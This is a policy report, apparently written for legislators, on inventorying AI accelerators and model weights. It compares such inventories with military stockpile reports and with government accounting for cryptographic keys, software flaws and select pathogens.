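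Auditors can check things that have no technical record. They can try to copy the weights from an account that should not have permission, search staff laptops, and ask engineers privately whether the list of sites is complete. Interviews and whistleblower protections are among the few methods that could reveal both an undeclared cluster and an undeclared copy of the weights, and Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective for many kinds of claim. Ansari describes a four-level audit scale by Brundage and colleagues, in which the top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on hardware samples, and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues say the highest levels are not yet feasible.

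### How ready the methods are

| Method | Rating by Scher and Thiergart, with development time | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | High; under 1 year | Near-term |
| Site visits with chip counts | High; under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Satellite images, or power and heat data | High for visual satellites; under 1 year | Currently deployable for coarse detection |
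| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeters | High; under 2 years | Not rated |
| Location by signal delay | High; 2 to 4 years | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Tamper-evident chips or cases | High; 1 to 5 years | Secure cases with a monitoring processor need research |

Ansari uses "near-term" for methods that need engineering work but no fundamental research. In all the ratings, the least sophisticated methods are the most ready, and a legislature could begin with a registry and site visits without waiting for new chips.

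These time estimates are expert judgements based mainly on published work, not trial results. They also depend on the opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that might spend billions of dollars evading the checks, and their estimate of two to four years for delay checks includes making the chips secure enough to withstand such a state. Nvidia had working software about a year after they wrote, but that doesn't show it would withstand a state that has the chips in its own laboratories.

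### Domestic audits and checks between rivals

An American agency has large advantages when it audits American companies. With a suitable statute, it can demand sales records, question employees and fine a company for a false declaration. Most of the errors it finds will be honest ones, such as a data hall that two offices each thought the other had reported. Those who cheat will mostly be what Ansari calls commercial actors, who might change some software or spread work across sites to stay under a threshold but are unlikely to take chips apart. To deter them, checks only need to make cheating more expensive than reporting.

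Nearly all of this changes between the United States and China. Neither government can subpoena the other's companies, and each would have to consider that the other might have hidden a flaw in the checking hardware. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. Ansari argues that a state with a good laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but not cheaply on thousands of them, and that the realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find.

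Inspection also gives the other side information. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. The article predicts the same problem with AI, because each extra assurance about a rival's computing may reveal something strategically valuable. Better tools for detecting violations can make this worse, even with the same data, because they are also better at extracting secrets.

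The Department of War's clusters fall between these cases. The government owns them and can order its staff to cooperate, but few auditors have clearance to enter. A classified site that no outsider has visited should not get the benefit of the doubt just because it is American.

### A confidence grade for each line

Members of Congress will not read audit methods for every figure, so each line of the report should carry two marks. A letter gives its accuracy:

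- **A:** an independent auditor checked a random sample in the past year.
- **B:** independent records agree with the entry.
- **C:** the custodian certified it and nobody has checked.
- **D:** the figure is an outsider's estimate.

A number gives its completeness. **1** means that an independent source gives a total within 5% of the declared one, **2** means that a rougher independent check exists, and **3** means that there is none. A well-run American inventory might reach these grades in its second year:

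| Line of the report | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by model | A1 | Sampled serial numbers; manufacturers' delivery lists |
| Sites | A2 | Visits; electricity and satellite data |
| Owners and tenants | B2 | Bills; tenants' own filings |
| Utilisation | B2 | Bills; electricity data |
| Versions of each model | A2 | Hashes checked on site; unexplained chip-hours |
| People who can copy the weights | A3 | Auditors' tests of accounts |
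| Stored copies of weights | B3 | Access logs; custodian's register |
| Deleted weights | C3 | Custodian's statement |
| A rival's chips | D2 | Trade data; satellite images |

Scoring truth and completeness separately matters because a single score would mislead readers, particularly about model weights. Auditors may confirm every name on a custodian's access list but have no independent way to find out about anyone missing from it.

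Agencies could also grade themselves too generously. An auditor who doesn't work for the reporting agency should assign the grades, and the report should print beside each grade the number of checks, the errors found and any gap between totals. If a custodian refuses entry or an audit is more than a year old, the line should lose its A, whatever the reason.

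## What military stockpile reports contain, and which parts carry over

Even if an auditor confirmed that the Department of War has 45,000 working accelerators, a committee wouldn't know whether to buy more, because a count doesn't show how many the Department needs. Congress has had the same problem with missiles, tanks, warheads and metals. For several of these, it makes officials report both a count and a requirement, which is the quantity they would need for a stated purpose, such as fighting a particular war.

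### Four reports and their current citations

Section 222c of title 10 of the United States Code (10 U.S.C. 222c) requires the chief of each armed force except the Coast Guard to tell the defence committees every year how many of each munition the force will need and how many it expects to have. The chief may delegate this task only within that force, so a central budget office cannot submit the figures.

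Prepositioned equipment is equipment the military stores near where a war might happen, so that troops can fly in and collect it. *Annual report on prepositioned materiel and equipment*, 10 U.S.C. 2229a, required the Secretary of Defense to report how full each set was, what condition it was in, and which items units had taken out and returned. This duty ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the Code. Senators still make decisions about the stocks. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its 2027 defence bill would ban spending money to remove the Army's sets from Europe.

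The nuclear report has two parts, both of which the fiscal 2026 defence act moved from title 50 to title 10 of the U.S. Code in December 2025. One is the stockpile plan, formerly 50 U.S.C. 2523 and now 10 U.S.C. 6114, *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan*. In it, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, gives the number and age of each warhead type and the numbers planned for the next 20 years. According to history notes in the U.S. Code, the same act abolished a shorter summary that Congress received in the years between full reports.

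The law requiring the annual condition assessment, formerly 50 U.S.C. 2525, is now 10 U.S.C. 6117, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the heads of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the commander of American nuclear forces assess the weapons they are responsible for. Teams that include experts from the other two laboratories challenge each laboratory's findings. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must send the reports to the president unchanged, though they may add comments, and the president forwards everything to Congress. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes the laboratory's assessment as nearly 14 months of work by more than 1,000 staff to produce a document of about 100 pages.

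The U.S. Code's *Biennial report on stockpile requirements* section (50 U.S.C. 98h-5) covers the National Defense Stockpile, a reserve of metals and other materials for wartime industry. The Secretary of Defense recommends how much to hold, which must be enough for the country to replace its munitions and weapons within three years of the end of an assumed war. A separate yearly plan, under the Code's *Reports* section, covers the stockpile's purchases and barter deals.

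| | Munitions | Prepositioned equipment | Nuclear plan | Nuclear assessment | Strategic materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 10 U.S.C. 222c | 10 U.S.C. 2229a | 10 U.S.C. 6114 | 10 U.S.C. 6117 | 50 U.S.C. 98h-5 |
| Items counted | Each type of munition, worldwide | Major equipment and spare parts in each set | Warheads by type, active and inactive | None | Materials in shortfall |
| Condition | Not required | By category or item | Age; doubts about recertifying a type | Safety, reliability, performance, effectiveness | Not required |
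| Requirement | By war plan and other needs | Assumptions behind stock levels | Planned numbers for 20 years | None | Enough to rearm within three years of a war |
| Shortfall | Production and money needed to close it | Time and money to close it; war plans affected | Whether budgets can support the plan | Problems found, and any nuclear test needed to resolve them | Priorities and cost, in a yearly briefing |
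| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly until 2021 | Every two years | Yearly | Every two years |
| Who answers for it | Each service chief | Secretary of Defense | Head of the nuclear agency | Laboratory heads and nuclear commander | Secretary of Defense |
| Secrecy | Not specified | Unclassified, with optional annex | Unclassified, with optional annex | Classified only | Not specified |

None of these officials has to certify under penalty that the count is correct, so the 90-day certification in the Banks–Gillibrand bill would be stricter than the rules for missiles. The closest equivalent is in the nuclear assessment, where a laboratory head has to give a personal judgement that a superior cannot rewrite. The munitions statute doesn't require the services to count missiles that are ready to fire separately from those awaiting repair.

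### How the munitions report leads to a decision

The requirement in the munitions report is "unconstrained", meaning that officers work out what they would need before considering what the budget allows. They break it down by war plan, including plans for wars with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and add other needs such as homeland defence and training. Suppose the Army submitted these figures for an imaginary missile:

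| Line | Missiles |
|---|---|
| War plans | 2,600 |
| Current operations and forces abroad | 400 |
| Strategic readiness, homeland defence and air defence | 500 |
| Training and testing | 500 |
| Total requirement | 4,000 |
| Expected worldwide inventory | 2,200 |
| Shortfall | 1,800 |

The Army must also give the production that would close the gap by the end of the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, and the cost in each year:

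*Yearly production needed = (requirement − holdings) ÷ years available*

That comes to 360 missiles a year, or $1.44 billion at $4 million each. A companion report under 10 U.S.C. 222d is due within 30 days and covers industry's limits for each munition, planned purchases, and average unit cost. If the Army plans to buy only 200 missiles a year, it will still be 800 short after five years. Members can then pay for a bigger production line, or accept the gap and ask which war plan has to change.

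The services must also calculate a requirement for a long war by doubling the duration of each war plan. If forces kept firing at the same rate, the war-plan line would rise to 5,200 and the total to 6,600. The total requirement would be 65% higher, but the production needed to meet it would rise from 360 a year to 880, nearly two and a half times as many. Because the shortfall is the requirement minus the stock on hand, a modest change in the assumed war can greatly change the cost of closing it. Members therefore need to see the assumptions as well as the total.

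The Secretary of Defense must also include the production figures in the Department's budget process. Congress can use the same logic to set targets for factories. The House Armed Services Committee's *NDAA*, a fact sheet on the House's 2027 defence bill, lists a provision for the Army to reach a production capacity of 100,000 artillery shells a month and meet its munitions requirement.

### Torpedoes and fighters in the 2027 bills

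The House bill would extend this approach to torpedoes. Its text, as published by Bill Sponsor, would give the Navy 90 days after enactment to develop a strategy that includes the minimum stocks needed for at least two simultaneous regional conflicts. The Navy would have to state how many torpedoes it expects to fire, what limits production, and whether it could store, move and reload them in wartime. It would also brief the defence committees on when stocks would run out. For example, if the Navy had 600 torpedoes and fired 12 a day in each of two wars, it would run out in 25 days.

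The House text would require the Navy to determine a minimum torpedo inventory, but it doesn't specify a number or prohibit the Navy from falling below the minimum. Naval News' *US Navy Directed by Congress to Overhaul Torpedo Inventories for Two-War Strategy* overstates the provision by describing it as setting inventory floors that the Navy must keep on hand at all times.

Committees in both chambers have proposed requiring the Air Force to keep at least 1,800 fighter aircraft from October 2026 to October 2035. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) adds that at least 1,369 must be "combat-coded" by the end of 2030, meaning that they are assigned to combat units and maintained for immediate use. This count includes backups and replacements for expected losses. If the Air Force only just met both minimums, it could have 431 fighters in other roles, such as training.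 A similar pair of figures for accelerators would show how many the Department owns and how many it could use immediately.

The fighter floor also shows the risk of setting a fixed number, though. Both bills count any crewed aircraft in a fighter role whose designation begins with F or A, so an A-10 from the early 1980s counts as much as a new F-35. They also exclude the uncrewed jets the Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. If Congress set a similar floor for accelerators, the Department could meet it with old chips and might be unable to retire them even when fewer new ones would do more work with less electricity. A floor in H100-equivalents would avoid that problem but would still go out of date as the leading clusters grew.

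### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's reports on prepositioned stocks for several years. In 2011 GAO found that the latest report covered all six required subjects, but that the Pentagon had little guidance connecting the stocks to national military objectives. Congress then doubled the number of required subjects, and GAO (2016) found that the report for fiscal 2014 covered all 12. However, the report's cost estimates for filling shortfalls had weaknesses, and the Pentagon had not done the risk assessments that its own policy required to support the risks it described. Similarly, a custodian could complete every field in an AI inventory and still give a committee no good reason to believe the figure for unmet need.

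Other audits have examined whether the Pentagon knows what it owns. In May 2023 GAO reported that contractors had lost more than a million F-35 spare parts, worth over $85 million, since 2018. The programme office had reviewed less than 2% of those losses. The government owned the parts, but contractors held them and kept the records. The same arrangement would apply to many of the government's accelerators and model weights.

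In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general examined weapons sent to Ukraine that were sensitive enough to need tracking by serial number. As of June 2023, inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of weapons, or 59%. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted the weapons, and an overdue count in a war zone is weak evidence of theft. An AI inventory should therefore list "not yet counted" separately from "missing".

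These audits examined particular weaknesses, so they don't give an error rate for missile counts in general. They do suggest that matching the military's record-keeping would not be enough for AI companies. The Department failed every annual financial audit from 2018 to 2025, partly because it could not properly document its property. In 2007, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed that the warheads had left their storage site.

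### Comparing missiles, chips and weights

| Field | Missiles | Compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Ready, under repair or expired | Running, faulty or in storage | Intact or corrupted; latest hazard tests |
| Named custody | The depot's commander | The cluster's operator | Every organisation with a complete copy |
| Replacement time | Factory lead time | Time to get chips, power and a building | Minutes with a backup, months without |
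| Requirement against holdings | Missiles for each war plan | Chips for each network in a crisis | Models needed on each network |
| Personal responsibility | A service chief | An agency head or company executive | The same, for known copies only |
| Fixed quantity | Yes | Yes for chips, but each generation does more work | No |
| Use by consumption | Firing destroys the missile | Use takes up time, not chips | No |
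| Exclusive possession | Yes | Partly, because outsiders can rent chips remotely | No |
| Government ownership | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no |

The first five fields carry over, with some changes. A missile's condition can be judged largely by whether it would work, but to judge a model's, a committee also needs recent hazard tests. The nuclear assessment is a better guide than the munitions report because it covers quality separately from quantity and includes challenges from experts at other laboratories. Such challenges would be harder to arrange for AI, because the federal government owns all three weapons laboratories and can order them to share data, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors. Government testers would probably have to review the results instead, and they couldn't take 14 months because several newer models would have come out by then.

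Replacement time would be especially useful to a legislature. If a fire destroyed the Ohio cluster, its owner would have to buy 100,000 chips and find a site with 145 megawatts of spare power. If the same fire destroyed the only copy of Heron, retraining it would take about 70 days on a cluster of that size. If the developer had one backup elsewhere, it could restore the model over a fast link in under half an hour. An inventory should therefore record how long a custodian would need to replace its holdings if it lost its largest site.

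Military stockpiles and compute differ in how they are consumed. An unfired missile can still be used next year, but when a chip sits idle on Monday, the work it could have done that day is lost, even though the chip can still run on Tuesday. In this respect a cluster is more like a power station than an ammunition depot, because its owner can't save unused hours for later. A military planner is pleased to see a full depot, but a hall full of idle accelerators may be a sensible reserve or a waste of money, and the count alone doesn't show which.

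Exclusive possession matters when legislators compare two countries. If an enemy captures 100 American missiles, the American total falls by 100 and the enemy's rises by 100. Copying Heron would change only the enemy's total, so subtracting one country's number of models from the other's would be a poor measure of who is ahead.

For private compute, the strategic-materials report is a better model than the munitions report because it already deals with supplies that the government doesn't own. To work out how much metal to store, the Secretary must estimate domestic production, imports that would still arrive in wartime, and how much civilians could do without. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials* lists private stockpiles and nondisclosure agreements with industry among the issues facing Congress. AI companies would raise similar concerns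 about trade secrets.

### What a requirement for compute would be

A compute requirement has to start from the work people would need to do. Suppose the Department of War expects 5,000 intelligence analysts to be on duty in a crisis, each using 20 AI agents, and each agent generates 50 tokens a second. The analysts would need 5 million tokens a second in total. If one running copy of Heron uses 16 chips and produces 2,000 tokens a second, the Department would need 2,500 copies, which use 40,000 chips.

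*Chips needed = (users × agents each × tokens per second) ÷ tokens per second from one copy × chips per copy*

Officials could do the same for other jobs and add a margin for faults. For one classified network, the result might look like this, in H100-equivalents:

| Job | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| Cyber defence | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Logistics and planning | 5,000 | 15,000 |
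| Training and testing models | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Margin for faults, 10% | 3,300 | 9,000 |
| Total | 36,300 | 99,000 |

If the Department has 45,000 chips on this network, it has 8,700 more than it needs in peacetime and 54,000 fewer than it needs in a crisis. Officials who call its clusters redundant and officials who say it needs more could therefore both be right. A committee considering AI Arsenal would have to decide how much to spend on reducing the crisis shortfall, and the Department could reduce it without buying all the chips. If contractors have agreed to hand over 25,000 suitable chips within a day, the shortfall drops to 29,000. This arrangement is the AI version of civilian austerity, because the contractors' other customers would lose their service. An official would also have to check that the contractors hadn't promised the same chips to another agency.

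The calculation needs a separate line for each network, because spare chips on an unclassified network in one state may not help analysts working with secret material in another, at least until someone has moved and cleared the machines.

These requirements are much less stable than those for missiles. The analysts would need 20,000 chips if engineers doubled the number of tokens each copy produced, or 80,000 if each analyst began using 40 agents. Either could happen between the budget request and the delivery of the chips. The report should therefore give a range and state the assumptions that affect it most, much as the materials report must examine other war scenarios and their effect on the recommended stock.

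The requirement for training is harder still to set, because it depends on what others are doing. The number of missiles needed for a war depends largely on the number of targets, which is finite, but a requirement to train a better model than China's has no natural limit, since each side can raise the other's requirement by buying more chips. A committee should ask for separate figures for the compute needed to run necessary services and the compute needed to compete at the frontier, because the second would dominate a combined figure.

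For model weights, the requirement should be a short list of the abilities that must be available on each network and the number of sites that need a copy for those abilities to survive one fire or cyber-attack. Two or three sites may be enough. Unlike a missile requirement, it needs a maximum as well as a minimum, because each extra site is another place the weights could be stolen from.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 bill would require the Secretary to write a strategy and roadmap for private data centres on military installations. Members could ask that the roadmap begin with a requirement for each network, so that they could judge whether too many or too few buildings were planned.

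### The case for the stockpile model

Without a requirement, Congress has to take a request for compute on trust. The Department of War asked for AI Arsenal without saying how many chips it would buy or what work they would do. A service chief who asked for missiles that way would still have to tell Congress how many each war plan requires. If the government is going to treat compute as a military asset, it is hard to see why requests for compute should face an easier test than requests for artillery shells.

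Clusters also resemble munitions in that nobody can produce them quickly, and this similarity matters most in an emergency. In 2026 customers could not get enough accelerators, and rental prices rose even for old chips. A government that discovered its shortage in the first week of a crisis would be bidding for the same chips as everyone else.

Requirements for ordinary stockpiles also rest on guesswork, so supporters of a compute requirement can answer the objection that theirs would. Until October 1994, American law based the materials requirement on a conventional global war lasting at least three years, with the whole economy mobilised. After the Cold War, Congress replaced this with a smaller emergency, and in 1996 it tied the scenario to the one used in defence planning. These revisions changed the requirement without any change to the stockpile itself. Congress could do this because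 the assumptions were in the statute, where members could argue about them. A rough compute figure with stated assumptions would give a committee something to challenge, which it doesn't have now.

Finally, the Department already has offices that know how to write requirements, and the committees have staff with security clearances who can interpret them. Adding an AI section to a familiar report could therefore take much less time than setting up a new institution.

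### The case that the model misleads

In a stockpile report, a shortfall is a problem, and the usual remedy is to buy more. That works fairly well for shells. But people can find a use for almost any amount of compute, so an "unconstrained" requirement would nearly always exceed what the Department had. The officials who wrote the requirement would also receive the chips. Even if they were honest, optimistic estimates of how many agents each analyst would use would be enough to produce a shortfall every year.

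The military reporting model also encourages buying early and holding reserves, which is expensive when chips become outdated so quickly. If new chips kept getting 1.6 times as fast each year and prices stayed level, the same money would buy about 2.6 times as much capacity in two years as it does today. A stored missile also loses some reliability over two years, but newer missiles don't improve as quickly as chips.

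A stockpile report on model weights could mislead legislators, because members used to missile reports would naturally read more copies or more sites as strength rather than risk. If Congress required the report to be submitted only in classified form, like the nuclear assessment, outside researchers could not point out the mistake.

A military report would also leave out most of what matters. If the Department received all the money in the AI Arsenal request and bought about 860,000 H100-equivalents, it would have roughly 4% of the world total as of May 2026. Members could read a precise account of that 4% and wrongly think they had an overview of American AI.

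### Using the model where it fits

The case for the stockpile model is stronger for clusters that the government owns and uses to run its own services. The chips are physical objects that officials can count, and somebody should be able to say what they are for. The objection about endless demand is serious, but it is a reason to scrutinise the requirement rather than omit it. For weights, the objections outweigh the case for the model, so a legislature should borrow the condition, custody and responsibility fields and leave out any target for the number of copies.

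Someone other than the buyer should check the requirement for compute. The Nuclear Weapons Council assesses the nuclear plan within 180 days, but its members are senior defence and energy officials with their own stake in the programme. The prepositioning statute had a better arrangement, which required the Department to give GAO the data and preliminary results before each report went to Congress so that auditors could start early. That duty ended in September 2015, six years before the report itself did. If Congress revived the arrangement for compute, GAO's auditors should start with the assumptions, such as the 20 agents for each analyst, because a small change in them would alter the requirement more than any likely error in counting the chips.

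## How governments account for keys, software exploits and pathogens

Governments hold several things that, like model weights, a thief can reproduce from one sample. These include the cryptographic keys that protect secret messages, undisclosed software flaws, and dangerous pathogens. American officials have accounting rules for all three. Military stockpile reports are a poor guide to tracking weights, because weapons such as missiles can't be copied over a network.

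### Cryptographic keys

A cryptographic key is a secret number used to scramble and unscramble messages. A modern key can be 256 bits long, or 64 characters when written out, so anyone who sees one could copy it by hand. Even so, the American government tracks many of the keys for its classified networks individually. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets the basic rules in its Instruction 4005, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and the armed services add their own.

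Each physical key has a title, an edition, a register number and a code that determines how closely officials track it. Under the strictest code, a central office knows which account holds the item from production to destruction. Less sensitive items need only a running count, or a signed receipt followed by local records.

Every organisation that holds keys appoints an account manager, formerly called a custodian, and at least one alternate. When a key moves to another account, the receiving manager signs for it. At least every six months, the manager and a witness check the keys in the safe against the central office's list. Nobody may handle top-secret keys alone, and the safe has two locks so that no one person can open it. Once a key expires, two people destroy it, normally within 12 hours, and both sign a destruction report. The central office then removes the key from the account.

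Electronic keys are harder to track because staff can copy them between devices in seconds. The central office may know which account received a key without knowing how many copies the account's staff have made. The devices that carry keys therefore log each transfer, and someone at the account has to review the logs.

A missing key, a torn package or an inventory that doesn't add up triggers an incident report. The authority over the group that shares the key can then order everyone in it to switch to a new one. An enemy who stole the old key can't use it to read messages sent after the switch, but can still read any earlier ones they recorded.

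Heron's developer would have no such option. Even if it trained a new model, moved its customers over and deleted every authorised copy of the old one, the thief's copy would still work. Changing passwords would stop an intruder who was using the developer's servers, but not one who had already copied the files.

Replacing a key works only if everyone stops trusting the old one. In October 2026 someone sent browser makers eight private keys, originally issued by an Indian authority, that were far too short to be safe. One was the number 4. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, revoking such keys in the central databases is manageable, but checking every system is hard. Major browsers keep their blacklists current, while many Linux systems need a software update and some tools on Apple computers need a manual fix.

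Congress doesn't appear to receive a regular count of keys. The closest regular report is the one the NSA's director must send each year to the intelligence, appropriations and armed services committees under 50 U.S.C. 3314. It covers national security systems that officials have decertified but still use, systems known to break the security rules, and organisations that haven't given the director enough access or information to judge their systems. The last item would be worth copying into an AI inventory, because a list of custodians that refused to answer would show a committee where the totals are least reliable.

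### Undisclosed software flaws

When an American agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into a rival's computers, or it can tell the maker so that everyone gets a fix. Agencies decide between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose current policy dates from November 2017. The agency submits the flaw, and officials from several departments compare its value for intelligence with the harm it could do to people who use the software. If they keep it secret, they review that decision every year.

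Some flaws never reach this review, for example because an agreement with a foreign partner or a private company restricts what the government may disclose. Under 50 U.S.C. 3316a, the Director of National Intelligence must give the intelligence committees a yearly classified report with an unclassified appendix. The U.S. Code lists the counts they must contain:

| Count for the past year | Intelligence committees | Public |
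|---|---|---|
| Flaws submitted for review | Yes | No |
| How many of those the government disclosed | Yes | No |
| Flaws excluded from review, by category | Yes | No |
| All flaws disclosed through the process | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed flaws known to have a patch | Yes | Yes |
| Flaws the government is still keeping secret | Not required | No |

The appendix for fiscal 2023 was the first made public, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, and it seems to be the only one so far. Senator Ron Wyden published it, although the law has required the director of national intelligence to do so since 2022. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 disclosures, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that officials had reconsidered after an earlier year's review. It gives the number patched as unknown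 because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Congress had required a number that nobody was collecting, and a law on AI inventories could easily do the same with utilisation or copies of weights. Such a law should therefore require custodians to keep the underlying records as well as report the total.

The last row of the table is the bigger gap. The counts cover what happened during a year, but the size of the stock also depends on what came before:

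*Flaws still secret = opening stock + new submissions − disclosures − flaws that others found*

Suppose the government began a year with 100 secret flaws, submitted 50 new ones and disclosed 39, while outsiders found 7 of the rest. It would end the year with 104. The required counts include the 50 and the 39, but not the 100 or the 7, so a member of the intelligence committees couldn't calculate the total without asking for more information.

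In 2019 Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to tell the congressional intelligence committees, for each intelligence agency, the title of the official who decides whether a software flaw must go to review. An agency that significantly changes how it makes that decision must report the change to the committees within 30 days. An AI inventory has the same weakness, because each developer decides which of its models need a separate entry, so a legislature could ask who makes that decision.

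Agencies also buy exploits. A separate section, 50 U.S.C. 3242 (*Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities procured by intelligence community*), requires yearly reports on certain purchases, but only through 2026, and officials may classify the whole report. Its definition covers tools and code as well as flaws. That definition would be a better starting point for a law on weights than the VEP counts alone, because a thief who steals a working tool has less left to do than one who learns about a flaw.

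### How long an exploit stays secret

An exploit can lose most of its value if somebody else finds the same flaw and the software's maker fixes it, even if nobody touches the agency's files. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied just over 200 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that an exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They also estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stock within a year.

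Those figures suggest that a government could keep a flaw for years with little risk that a rival would find it too, but that risk is probably higher now. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In October, two members of a cyber-defence group led by OpenAI independently found the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by tens of millions of web applications.

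Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. It plans to cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was seeing more rediscovery and no longer believed a flaw could stay private for months. Anthropic sells the kind of model that finds these flaws, though Project Zero has reached much the same view. Neither has published a new average to compare with RAND's, and flaws that AI tools find easily may differ from those that an intelligence agency chooses to keep.

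Double counting also increases as more people rediscover the same flaws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse set up under Executive Order 14409, which checks reports of flaws found with AI and merges duplicates. A hash can identify duplicate weight files, but no method that simple can match two separately trained models with the same dangerous skill.

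If someone steals an exploit, its owner can tell the software's maker so it can fix the flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the NSA, in March 2017, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable hundreds of thousands of computers without the fix, including many in British hospitals. The fix protected anyone who installed it, but a developer could do far less about a stolen model.

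### Pathogens and toxins

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax and the poison ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. Its inventory rules separate toxins from living agents, which can reproduce.

As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records* section requires a record of a toxin's starting quantity, its current quantity, and the amount used or destroyed on each occasion. If a laboratory started with 100 milligrams, used 20 and destroyed 30, an inspector can check that 50 remain. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, staff must record what remains in each vial after every use. The program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* makes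 no exception for working stock.

The same arithmetic fails for bacteria because they multiply. If someone removes a hundredth of a vial and the bacteria double seven times, the culture will contain more than the original vial did. Weighing the vial to detect the missing 1% would tell a laboratory almost nothing. The rules therefore don't require a current quantity for a living agent. For each agent in long-term storage, a laboratory must record the strain, the containers it received and their source, the building, room and freezer, and who removed and returned the material. It must also keep a list of everyone with approved access, a log of every entry to the area, and a written explanation of any discrepancy.

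The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concludes that relying too heavily on counting vials gives a false sense of security, and that laboratories should control access and record which agents they have and where. Scientists quoted in The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* said much the same.

Yet the same article has a good argument for counting. In June 2009 the Army's main biodefence laboratory announced that it had found 9,220 samples that were not in its records. Some were decades old, stored before the rules existed. A list of approved staff would not have revealed them. Counting couldn't show whether anyone had grown an extra culture, but it did find material that nobody knew they were responsible for.

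### Losses and releases in 2024

The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 was still the newest listed on CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* page in July 2026. In 2024, 230 organisations were registered with the program, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, and inspectors made 196 visits.

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. A loss means that a laboratory cannot account for material, not necessarily that the material has left the building. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In two further cases, laboratories found material that was outside registered space or not listed in their inventories.

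There were 273 reports of releases, a category that includes needlesticks, animal bites and spills outside a safety cabinet. None of the releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories filed 190 of the reports. Many such laboratories test patient samples and learn only afterwards what they were handling.

Losses looked similar in the programme's early years. HHS and USDA's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, which covers February 2003 to December 2006, lists 28 possible losses, of which twelve involved incomplete shipments and ten were inventory discrepancies. If AI companies had to report missing weights, most of their early reports would probably come from paperwork errors too, and a legislature shouldn't treat each one as a theft.

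A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must notify the government immediately and send a completed form within seven days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the laboratory must report the agent, the estimated quantity, the likely time, the room, and the police or other agencies it has told. The regulator keeps a national database of which organisations have which agents and who may handle them, while the laboratory keeps the vial records. Congress gets a yearly report on the number and nature of thefts, losses and releases. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) traces this requirement to two laws passed in 2002. This arrangement would also work well for model weights, with the custodian keeping file-level records, but legislators would also need the list of holdings, which the 2002 laws don't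 require the yearly report to include.

### The three systems beside weights

| | Keys | Software flaws | Pathogens | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials count | Numbered items; quantities for some | Flaws reviewed and disclosed each year | Stored items for living agents; quantity for toxins | Versions, sites and people who can copy the files |
| Who answers for it | The account manager | The official who decides whether a flaw goes to review | The laboratory's responsible official | A named person at each custodian |
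| What triggers a report | A missing item, broken seal or unexplained discrepancy | A flaw nobody has disclosed; the yearly deadline | Theft, loss or release | Signs of copying, or a copy outside an approved site |
| Remedy after a loss | Replace the key | Tell the maker, who issues a patch | Treat people exposed; use vaccines where they exist | None for the stolen copy |

The last column describes what a system for weights could look like, not a rule in force.

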